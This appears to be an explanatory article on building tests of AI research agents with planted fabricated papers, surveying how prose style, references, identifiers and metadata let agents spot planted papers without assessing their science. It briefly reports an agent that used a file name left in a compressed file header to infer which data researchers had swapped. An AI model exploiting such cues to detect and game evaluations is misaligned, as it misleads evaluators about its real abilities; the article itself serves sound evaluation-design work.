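# Surface cues that give away fabricated papers planted to test AI research agents

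## What is a planted paper meant to test, and when is a cue a shortcut?

A planted paper is a fabricated or altered scientific study that evaluators put into a closed collection of documents to test an AI system. The system is usually an agent, which here means a language model that searches the collection and reads papers in several steps before it answers a question. The agent doesn't know which papers are planted. It has failed to notice that a study is unsound if it relies on a planted paper, but if it sets the paper aside, evaluators would like to conclude that it judged the science correctly.

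That conclusion is often unsafe, because a fabricated paper can differ from a genuine one in ways unrelated to science. Its prose may sound machine-written. It may have no citations, name a journal that does not exist, or be a different file type from the rest of the collection. An agent that notices any of these can reject the right papers without assessing any research.

### The test from start to finish

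Suppose evaluators want to know which treatment of lettuce seed gives the best germination in hot soil. They assemble a test corpus, the closed collection of papers that the agent can search. It holds 200 papers on seed treatment, five of them planted. One planted paper reports that soaking seeds in a salt solution raises germination from 40% to 85%. A close reading of its methods section shows that the soaked seeds came from a fresh batch and the unsoaked seeds from a batch three years old. Age alone could explain the difference, so the soak may do nothing. This is a scientific defect, meaning a fault in the method, data, statistics or result that makes a paper's claim unreliable. The corpus also holds control papers, which are scientifically sound and serve as a comparison.

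The agent receives the question and a tool that searches only the corpus. It runs queries, reads what it finds and recommends a treatment. The evaluators then decide whether the agent discounted each planted paper it opened, by leaving it out of the evidence, giving it little weight or naming the defect. They need to count planted papers that never came up in a search separately, because ignoring a paper the agent hasn't seen takes no judgement.

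*DRNOISE* (2026) is a test of this kind, though its questions concern suppliers, shipments and ledgers, not biology. In each of its 100 tasks, the corpus contains two chains of records from which an agent can work out the answer, but no single record states it. The researchers run the agent once on that corpus and again after adding an ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer. Their main measure, conditional deference, is the percentage of tasks solved in the first run for which the agent gives the planted answer in the second. It ranged from 73% to 98% among the four models that did well on the clean corpus. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 tasks correctly when it had to search and 91 when the researchers gave it all the relevant records at once, so a test that didn't require searching would have missed most of its failures.

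Other tests place the fault elsewhere or score it differently. *DISCERN* (2026), a set of 203 life-science tasks, pairs clean datasets with versions that contain controlled defects. BioLP-bench, an earlier test described in *K-Bench* (2026), inserts errors into laboratory protocols. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, generated 5,933 misleading documents and counted only the final reports that endorsed the false conclusion. This count is simple but does not record why an agent rejected a document. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, gives priority to fully automatic scoring where the task allows it, then to grading by a validated model, with human scoring only as a last resort. An agent's recommended seed treatment can be scored automatically, but its reason for rejecting a paper probably needs a grader.

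Evaluators of AI in biology care about this skill because published methods often fail, and knowing which ones work is a large part of expertise. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites a well-known attempt to reproduce 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies, which succeeded for 11. An agent that takes such a literature at face value wastes laboratory time. The skill also matters for biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, argues that AI can lower barriers to misuse without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing capabilities. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sets its higher biological threshold at functionally replacing rare expert talent. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not reach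 that threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic card, lists "distinguishing workable from unworkable approaches" among that model's weaknesses. Planted papers let evaluators measure the skill on harmless subjects, such as lettuce seed.

### Hits, false alarms and shortcuts

The hit rate is the share of planted papers that the agent discounts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control papers that it discounts. Evaluators need both, because an agent that discounts every paper has a perfect hit rate even though it can't tell planted papers from controls.

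False alarms can also be concentrated in one class of genuine documents, which an overall average can hide. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to judge news articles. Two of them called genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while the other two showed no comparable gap. Something similar could happen to sound papers from small journals, so it makes sense to break down the false-alarm rate by type of control paper.

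A shortcut is a feature that predicts which papers are planted but carries no information about whether their science is sound. Many shortcuts lie in a paper's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it and where it was published. Others lie in its metadata, such as its authors, journal, date, identifier and citation count. Shortcuts arise because evaluators usually make the planted papers by one process and collect the control papers by another, and each process leaves its own traces. *DRNOISE* replaced every document's identifier with a neutral code so that no agent could infer a document's role from its name.

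An invented example shows how much damage a shortcut can do. Say that 60% of the planted papers carry a giveaway that the agent always catches, and that among the rest it detects the scientific defect 25% of the time. If g is the share of planted papers with a giveaway and d is the agent's rate of detecting defects, then

hit rate = g + (1 − g) × d = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Suppose an agent rejects 70 of 100 planted papers, 60 because of a giveaway and 10 because of the science. The evaluators then remove only the giveaways. The agent caught 10 of the other 40 papers on the science, so if the defects in the 60 are equally hard to find, its hit rate falls from 70% to 25%.

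Besides inflating scores, giveaways shrink the differences between agents. An agent that uses them scores 60% if it never detects a defect and only 80% if it detects half. Giveaways can also reverse a ranking. A second agent that ignores them and detects half of all defects scores 50%, which is lower than the first agent's score, although it detects twice as many defects. The false-alarm rate doesn't reveal these problems if no control paper carries the giveaway. Relying on the giveaway then causes no false alarms, so the agent appears careful as well as good at detecting defects.

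Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured a gap of this sort on real biology tasks. They gave agents 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then withdrew or reversed the evidence for the answer in versions of the files, and credited a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. In one run, an agent noted that a marker gene was missing from the dataset but chose it anyway because it was the only option left.

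The agents in that study mostly bypassed the evidence by using prior knowledge, which is not a surface cue. But during development, one agent used a surface cue, a file name left in the header of a compressed file, to work out which data the researchers had swapped.

Zhang and Li also prove that no scoring rule based only on the original run can establish whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence. Two agents can take identical steps and give identical answers on one version of the evidence, yet respond differently once the evidence changes. The proof applies to planted papers, so a single rejection of the lettuce paper cannot show whether the agent was responding to the old seed batch or to an odd-looking journal name. Even if the agent correctly remarks on the seed batch, it may have become suspicious for another reason and looked for a fault afterwards.

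### What style can identify

Writing style is the most obvious candidate for a shortcut. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can detect that a machine wrote a text and, separately, whether it can detect that a text is false. They trained Grover, a neural network built to detect machine-written news, on labelled examples of each task.

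It identified the writer with 94% accuracy on articles that a language model had written in full, and with 95% accuracy on human articles to which a model had added as little as one sentence.

In one experiment, a language model extended CNN articles with short answers to questions, and people labelled each answer true or false. Because the model wrote all the answers, a detector could not use authorship to tell true from false. The detector's accuracy was 71%, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Some of that margin came from a small shortcut the researchers found in their own dataset, the length of the answers. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so false answers were longer on average, and a simple classifier that used only length was right 56% of the time. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

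In a second experiment, they changed the meaning of *New York Times* articles by adding and removing negations. The detector was right 53% of the time when an article had two such changes, barely better than chance, and 65% of the time when it had ten.

Schuster and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that people tend to change their wording when they lie, while a language model produces true and false statements in much the same style. On the CNN answers, a volunteer who had the same task as the detector scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, this only hints that looking things up helps.

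If a language model writes every planted paper and people wrote every control paper, a detector can use style to tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, without checking whether any result is right. The study's exact figures should not carry over to planted papers, because it used news articles and language models from 2019. Its detector was also trained on labelled examples, which an agent in a test normally has not seen. Without that training, it still recognised wholly machine-written articles 90% of the time, but it did no better than chance on human articles with some machine text added.

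### Whether checking the source should count

There is a serious case for treating provenance as legitimate evidence, not just as the contaminant it has seemed so far. Checking who published a study, and whether anyone has retracted it, is ordinary good practice. Publishers also use surface signs to screen for paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. An agent that is wary of the lettuce paper because no index lists its journal is acting as a sensible reviewer would, and a test that punishes or ignores this caution would be measuring an artificial kind of reading.

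People who build research agents already act on this view. *MagTrace* (2026), an agent that surveys the literature on magnetic materials, uses two of its six tools to check a paper's journal and retraction status. Chauhan wants evaluation metrics that reward awareness of retractions, and points out that a system cannot discount a retracted paper if the retraction is missing from what it reads. Removing provenance from a test corpus therefore removes part of the agent's real job from the test.

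In a test, the evaluators create the link between a paper's provenance and its unsoundness. A planted paper has no citations because someone wrote it last month, not because its seed comparison is flawed. An honest new preprint has no citations either. In the wider literature, a retraction notice is evidence about a paper because someone usually had a reason to issue it. A cue can therefore be evidence in ordinary research and a shortcut in a test corpus, depending on why it accompanies bad science.

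Even in ordinary research, provenance is a limited guide to whether a finding is reliable. The cancer studies that failed to reproduce were landmark papers. *MagTrace* ranks the evidence for a finding accordingly: agreement between independent research groups comes first, then recency and journal quality, then affiliations, funding, citation counts and peer review, which have only a slight effect on its confidence. *DRNOISE* has a stricter rule for its own documents. Apparent prestige alone cannot refute a claim, which is false only if the records contradict it.

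Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the score is for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a system card from July 2025, describes a similar problem with web browsing, where a model can score highly by finding an answer online without showing the capability that the evaluation was meant to measure. Looking up a journal or an answer is a legitimate skill, but a score made up largely of journal checks gives little information about whether an agent can tell a working method from a broken one.

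It is better to score source checking and scientific judgement separately than to combine them, because weaknesses in the two call for different remedies. A source-checking test would use papers whose status really differs, such as retracted and unretracted ones, and give the agent lookup tools. A test of scientific judgement would use papers with similar provenance and balance the cues across planted and control papers. A developer can give an agent a retraction database in an afternoon, but that won't help it notice that two groups of seeds differ in age. The distinction matters most for methods with little or no public record, such as a new preprint or a protocol passed between laboratories, because the agent has only the science to go on.

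Separate scores also protect against the opposite mistake. An agent with a poor judgement score may still be fairly reliable in practice if it checks sources well, and someone who saw only the judgement score would underrate it. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute RAND, warns that the meaning of such evaluations depends on design choices that are often implicit or poorly documented. Evaluators who publish a hit rate should state next to it whether provenance was available to the agent and whether using it earned credit.

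## How readily does machine-written prose give a fabricated abstract away?

Evaluators who need dozens of planted papers will usually have a language model write them. How easily the prose gives these papers away has changed several times since 2022. Most measurements come from abstracts or short passages, not whole papers, and nearly all concern who wrote a text rather than whether its findings are real.

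### The first studies of ChatGPT abstracts

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Gao, Howard and colleagues gave it the titles of 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals and asked for an abstract of each in the journal's style (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). ChatGPT could not see the papers, so it invented the results. Four members of the team, who knew only that the set was mixed, read 25 abstracts each. They recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). They found the task surprisingly hard, and the abstracts they suspected seemed vague and formulaic to them. The invented numbers helped little, because ChatGPT chose patient groups of about the right size for each disease.

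The GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from an earlier model, did better, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated abstract higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best cutoff, which the researchers picked using the same 100 abstracts, the detector caught 86% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. Its scores did not differ significantly between the generated abstracts that readers recognised and those they missed, so people and software were probably responding to different features.

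Gao and colleagues also ran plagiarism checkers, which scored the real abstracts higher because journals had already published them and the software found copies. The median score was 62.5% for real abstracts and 0% for generated ones on one checker, and 100 and 27 on another. In a planted-paper test, the equivalent cue would be that an agent might remember a genuine paper from its training data but could not remember a fabricated one written last month.

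Two other studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about how well human readers can recognise ChatGPT's abstracts. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, gave seven doctors 21 abstracts, 11 from ChatGPT and 10 from journals. Three orthopaedic residents were right in 22 of 63 judgements and three professors in 20 of 63, about a third each. Guessing would have been right about half the time. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, used 30 papers in basic biology and psychiatry, and their eight experts were right in 224 of 240 judgements (93%).

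The tasks were very different. Cheng and colleagues' experts had read each full paper before they saw two abstracts, the real one and one that a ChatGPT-based tool had written from the same text. The 240 judgements work out at one per expert per paper, so the experts were apparently choosing between the two versions. They could judge which summarised the paper better, and they rated the real abstracts far higher for quality (8.1 against 4.7 out of 10). The orthopaedic reviewers had nothing to compare the abstracts with.

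Still, the six specialists scored surprisingly far below chance, calling 35 of 60 real abstracts machine-written but only 17 of 66 generated ones. The sample is tiny, but they may have noticed real differences and interpreted them backwards. The seventh doctor, who was not an orthopaedic specialist but had an interest in statistics, got 16 of 21 right by treating mistakes in the presentation of statistics as a sign of a human author. That rule would wrongly classify as human-written planted papers whose defect is a statistical mistake.

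Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text tends to score low. Real abstracts from *Nature* averaged 166 and the generated versions 48. Despite this gap in averages, GPTZero, a commercial detector that used this measure, judged 20 of the 30 generated abstracts to be entirely human. In the format with four subheadings, the generated abstracts also had longer conclusions than the human-written ones (72 words against 41) and shorter results (59 against 85).

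Models newer than the first ChatGPT still show differences of this kind. In *Beyond Lemmas and Syntax*, Bagdasarov and Alves (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 write abstracts for computational linguistics papers from their full texts. The generated abstracts differed significantly from the human ones in surprisal, the quantity behind perplexity, and in how evenly information was spread through the text. Llama's abstracts spread information more evenly and were easier to process.

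### DAGPap22: a contest that was too easy

DAGPap22, a 2022 contest to detect machine-generated scientific text, is the clearest demonstration of how a detector can succeed for the wrong reasons. The publisher Elsevier and a French computer scientist organised it before ChatGPT was released. According to *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2022), the organisers collected excerpts from nine sources and labelled each source "real" or "fake". They gave contestants 5,327 labelled excerpts for training and used another 21,310 as the test set. About 69% of the excerpts in each set were fake.

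The organisers also trained a very simple classifier as a baseline. It uses only the words in an excerpt, gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection, and adds up the evidence that the excerpt is fake. Its accuracy on each source was as follows.

| Source of the excerpts | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, summarised by a language model | fake | 100% |
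| Abstracts from the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, summarised by the same model | fake | 99.9% |
| Development abstracts reworded by the paraphrasing tool Spinbot | fake | 98.9% |
| Retracted papers from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* | fake | 97% |
| Text that GPT-3 wrote from the first sentence of an abstract | fake | 95.5% |
| Text that GPT-Neo, a small model, wrote from the first sentence of a microprocessor abstract | fake | 87.3% |
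| Text that GPT-Neo wrote from the first sentence of a development abstract | fake | 74% |
| Original development abstracts | real | 57.4% |
| Original papers from earlier issues of *Microprocessors and Microsystems* | real | 57.3% |

The summaries were easy to catch because most began with one of a few stock openings, such as "This paper is focused on..." or "In this paper, the authors ...". Scientists seldom describe their own work as an outsider would. Spinbot instead replaced standard technical terms with odd synonyms, which integrity researchers call tortured phrases. The classifier could detect both kinds of text from a few words, without understanding the content.

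The classifier caught GPT-3's text more often than GPT-Neo's, even though GPT-3 was far larger and more fluent. Fluent prose can evidently still have a recognisable vocabulary, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a better model's text is harder to detect. The 97% on retracted papers somewhat surprised the organisers. Tortured phrases probably explain part of it, but the genuine papers used for comparison came from earlier issues of the journal, so changes in subject matter may also have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

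Despite these successes, the classifier mislabelled about 43% of the genuine excerpts as fake, as the bottom of the table shows. This had little effect on its overall score because most of the excerpts were fake. Neural networks did much better on both fake and genuine excerpts. Fourteen teams took part, and the two that published reports both scored above 99% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

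The organisers nevertheless concluded that Elsevier could not rely on such detectors, since any new text generator was likely to defeat them. The winner, Rosati (2022), agreed. *SynSciPass*, Rosati's paper, took a detector that scored 99.6 out of 100 on the contest's texts and tested it on 2,000 passages from Scielo, a collection of Latin American science. Half were English passages by human authors, and the other half were Google translations of their Spanish versions. The detector scored 52, no better than random labelling.

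Rosati then trained the same kind of network on a broader collection that included translations and paraphrases. Its score on the Scielo passages rose to 65.6, but calling every passage machine-written would have scored 66.7. The new detector flagged 94.5% of the translations, and only 50.2% of the passages it flagged were translations, so it also flagged about 94% of the human passages. In another experiment, Rosati removed the text of one generator, BLOOM, from the training data, and the score on BLOOM's text fell from 96 to 28.

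A planted-paper corpus recreates the conditions of DAGPap22 if one model writes every planted paper from one prompt. Even without labelled examples, an agent may notice that five papers out of 200 open the same way.

### Detectors and readers on current models

Detectors have kept up unevenly with the many models released since then. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts published in the multidisciplinary journal *PNAS* before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new abstract from them. The GPT-2 detector that reached an AUROC of 0.94 in Gao and colleagues' study had a median AUROC of 0.55 on these rewrites. Newer models may be only part of the reason, because the rewrites kept the content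 of human originals, while the earlier abstracts were entirely invented.

Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detectors caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites by the model version they were trained on. Even a word-frequency detector, a close relative of the DAGPap22 baseline, caught 92.9%. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually still caught more than 85% of a new version's rewrites, but they caught just 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. These two versions differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version performed on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85).

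Detection also depends on the instruction given to the model. In a smaller run with 500 abstracts, detectors with access to the right version caught a median of 97% of the two-stage rewrites, but 76% when the prompt only asked the model to improve clarity and coherence. Two people compared 80 of the rewrites with their originals and found that some added a closing remark about the importance of the work, lost specific details, or dropped a cautious word such as "weakly". Evaluators who have a model restyle a paper may therefore change its claims by accident.

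Commercial detectors rarely flag human writing, but the share of machine text they catch varies widely. Pangram, which some conferences and journals use for screening, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's study. It missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Overall, it missed a third of rewrites in the life sciences and 45% in the health sciences.

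The research organisation Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram, along with GPTZero and Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a short, plain prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. Of 495 human passages, Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. When the models imitated an author's style from samples, the detectors missed about a quarter of the scientific passages but very little of the fiction.

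Both studies used the same version of Pangram, so the difference in their results must come from the texts. Epoch AI's passages were longer and models wrote them from scratch, while the *PNAS* rewrites were short and kept a scientist's content. A planted paper that a model invents outright is closer to Epoch AI's passages. A genuine abstract that evaluators alter and have a model rewrite is closer to the *PNAS* texts, so it should be harder to spot by its prose.

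Human readers still vary as widely in how well they spot machine-written prose as they did in 2023, and experience with language models seems to explain much of the variation. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports 1,790 judgements of 300 non-fiction articles, some written by people and others by models of the time such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who rarely or never used such models were confident but poor at telling the two apart. Five annotators who often used them for writing did well.

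Language models are the most relevant readers in a test of agents, and they have become very good at recognising machine-written prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written the prose. The models had no tools, examples or special training. Across 36,427 documents from 24 collections, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as many as the latest version of the detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

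This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (a 2024 model), 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy correlated with models' general capability at 0.94. An agent in late 2026 may therefore recognise a planted corpus by its style even if no agent could in 2024.

Desai and colleagues asked their question directly, but an agent looking for the best seed treatment is not asked it. Even if the agent can recognise machine-written prose, it may not check for it or count it against a paper.

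The models' explanations also don't always show what their verdicts depended on. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt unchanged.

### Prose that resembles paper-mill work

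The largest attempt to detect fraudulent studies by their wording is a classifier from Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, described in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026). They suspected that paper mills reuse template sentences, changing only the gene or the disease. To detect this, they trained BERT, a small language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably sound ones. Most of these papers predate ChatGPT, so the classifier largely detects template writing by people.

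On papers outside its training data, the classifier caught 87% of paper-mill products and wrongly flagged 4% of the controls. On a second set, compiled by image-integrity experts, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 1% of the controls. The team then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

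Scancar and colleagues stress that a flagged paper resembles paper-mill papers but is not necessarily fraudulent. They estimate that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 70% of flagged papers would be correct hits, assuming the 4% false-alarm rate. With the 1% rate from the second set, that share would be about 92%. If only 3% of papers came from mills, an earlier estimate for biomedicine as a whole, it would be about 40% at the 4% rate.

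The control papers raise a more serious doubt. The researchers wanted controls that were almost certainly genuine, so they took most of them from Nordic institutions, highly cited Taiwanese work and four prestigious journals. Only 5% of the training controls came from Chinese institutions, while a large share of the paper-mill papers did. The classifier could therefore have learned cues to country, journal or topic along with the templates. The researchers acknowledge this risk but are reassured by the low number of false alarms and by the fact that Chinese papers made up 90% of the paper-mill papers the classifier missed. The low number of false alarms is weak evidence, because the controls contained few ordinary Chinese papers that the classifier could have flagged by mistake. The classifier later flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones.

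The team also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable DNA sequences or misidentified cell lines. It flagged 72% of them from the title and abstract alone, which contain little or no trace of those errors. So in the published literature, template prose is evidence that a paper is unreliable, because the same businesses produce the prose and the errors.

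### What the cue is worth when genuine authors use AI

All of these results depend on a contrast between fabricated and genuine prose, and that contrast is fading because scientists now write with the same models. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, measured the change in 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They used 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT. Suppose a share p of abstracts would contain a certain word without AI, the observed share is q, and AI had a part in writing a share β of all abstracts. If r is the share of those AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, then

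q = (1 − β) × p + β × r.

r is unknown, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, half of all abstracts contained the word "these" (q), compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT (p), so β was at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. With a large set of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them, so r is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to the true value of β.

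By this method, AI had a part in 53% of abstracts in 2025. In December of that year, it had a part in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). Across 2025, it ranged from 28% of British papers to 85% of South Korean ones. The estimates assume that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend, and this assumption becomes less certain each year as people pick up or avoid words typical of AI prose.

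Those favourite words change over time, so a list of suspicious words from two years ago is already a poor guide. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks them in abstracts from the publisher MDPI. The share of abstracts containing "enhance" rose from 3.1% in 2021 to 11.6% in 2025. The share containing "crucial" rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9%.

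However, an abstract written with some help from AI doesn't always read as machine-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The rates differed widely between fields, with Pangram flagging 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. After a model polished the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the newer ones, so even a genuine study can look artificial after one round of AI editing.

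An invented case shows what this does to the cue. Suppose that 5% of the papers in a literature are fake, that every fake abstract reads as machine-written, and that 20% of genuine abstracts do too. Among 1,000 papers there are 50 fakes, all of which get flagged, and 950 genuine papers, of which 190 get flagged. The chance that a flagged paper is fake is

50 / (50 + 190) ≈ 0.21.

Flagging abstracts that read as machine-written catches every fake, but only about one in five flagged papers is fake. That proportion would be 84% if only 1% of genuine abstracts read as machine-written. It would be 9% if 53% did, which is the share of 2025 abstracts with signs of AI use.

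The result depends just as much on how common fakes are. In the lettuce corpus, where five of the 200 papers were planted, the same 20% false-positive rate would mean flagging 39 genuine papers, and only 11% of flagged papers would be planted. If half the corpus were planted, that share would be 83%. A test with many planted papers therefore makes machine prose seem a more reliable sign of fabrication than it would be in a real literature search.

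The cue still carries some information, though. In the invented case, a flag raises the chance that a paper is fake from 5% to 21%, and the 760 papers without a flag are all genuine, so an agent could accept those without reading their methods. Evaluators can also now detect an agent that rejects everything with machine-sounding prose, because its false-alarm rate is 20%. The cue becomes uninformative only when planted and control papers read as machine-written equally often. Using control papers from before 2023 makes this harder to achieve, because almost none of them read as machine-written.

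A fabricated abstract may still be detectable when its prose matches that of genuine ones. Desai and colleagues also asked their models who had the ideas in a text, meaning what it claims and how it is organised. A genuine paper polished with AI contains human ideas in machine prose, while in a study invented by a model, both the ideas and the prose come from the machine. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 99.3% of texts with human ideas in machine prose and 89.2% of texts where both came from a machine. At those rates, a flag based on ideas in the invented literature would be right about 87% of the time, rather than 21%.

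That figure may not hold for research papers, because the sample included essays, news, fiction and reviews as well as academic writing. Models also differ on this task. When people retold a model's story ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. But a hastily invented study could well lack the features that the models cited, such as precise technical detail, which they took as a sign of human ideas. A planted study would be closer to a genuine 2026 paper if a person designed it and a model only wrote it up.

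Genuine papers can also be recognised from their prose. From the text alone, Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of a set of language-processing papers that had appeared after its training data ended. It did best on writers whose work it had probably seen often. Deleting the author list from the control papers may therefore still leave clues to who wrote them. If a planted paper's authors are invented, they have no earlier work for a model to recognise.

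## What do references, citation records, journals and file formats give away?

Evaluators who plant a fabricated paper have to invent its authors, journal, date, identifier and references, or leave them out. How easily an agent can expose the inventions depends mainly on whether it has web access during the test.

With live web access, an agent can look up a paper's identifier and find within seconds that nobody has registered it. In a closed index, where it can search only the test corpus, it has to rely on the paper itself, the other papers and what its model learned in training. Most references in a corpus of 200 papers on seed treatment point to work outside it, so failing to find a cited study there is almost no evidence that the study doesn't exist.

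*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an agent that searches a research group's own papers. Its operators can block outside access, allow only scholarly databases, or allow the whole web. Access to scholarly databases is enough to expose an unregistered identifier.

### Identifiers and references

Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the article's web page. An invented DOI can lead to a real article, so an agent has to follow the link and compare the title it finds with the title on the paper. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health, and it fabricated 35 of its 176 references. Of the 33 fabricated references with a DOI, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

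Genuine papers can fail the same check. Many old papers and theses have no DOI, and file conversion can damage one that exists. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit of survey articles about AI, found 29 DOIs that had probably lost their endings when software extracted the text from PDFs. Fischer and colleagues describe a subtler fault, in which the software picks up a cited work's DOI instead of the paper's own. The paper's record can then have another paper's title and authors.

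An agent can also check every work that a paper cites. In *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 research letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues audited the references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers dated January 2023 to February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive. They contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

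CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, describes how the review identified fake references. Software retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the printed reference. After filtering out likely false alarms, it searched for the remaining mismatches in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The review counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and as an ordinary error if the publication was real but the identifier was wrong.

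The audit described in University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The fabricated references fitted the papers' subjects, followed the correct format and named real researchers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so an agent can't rely on retraction notices to identify fabricated references.

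The true number is probably higher. The team estimated that 91% of the references its software flagged as fabricated really were, but *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, points out that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed. The audit also left out 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier, and fabricated references are probably less likely than real ones to have one.

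Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched by title, without needing identifiers, for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some real references fail such a search because software misread the title or no database lists the work, so the researchers measured how many titles went unmatched before language models came into use and counted only the later rise above that. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site. They estimate that there were 146,932 non-existent references across the four collections in 2025.

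That rate is far higher than the *Lancet* audit's, partly because of what the audit excluded. But Zhao and colleagues' method can't show which individual references are fake, and it would count any new kind of matching failure as fabrication.

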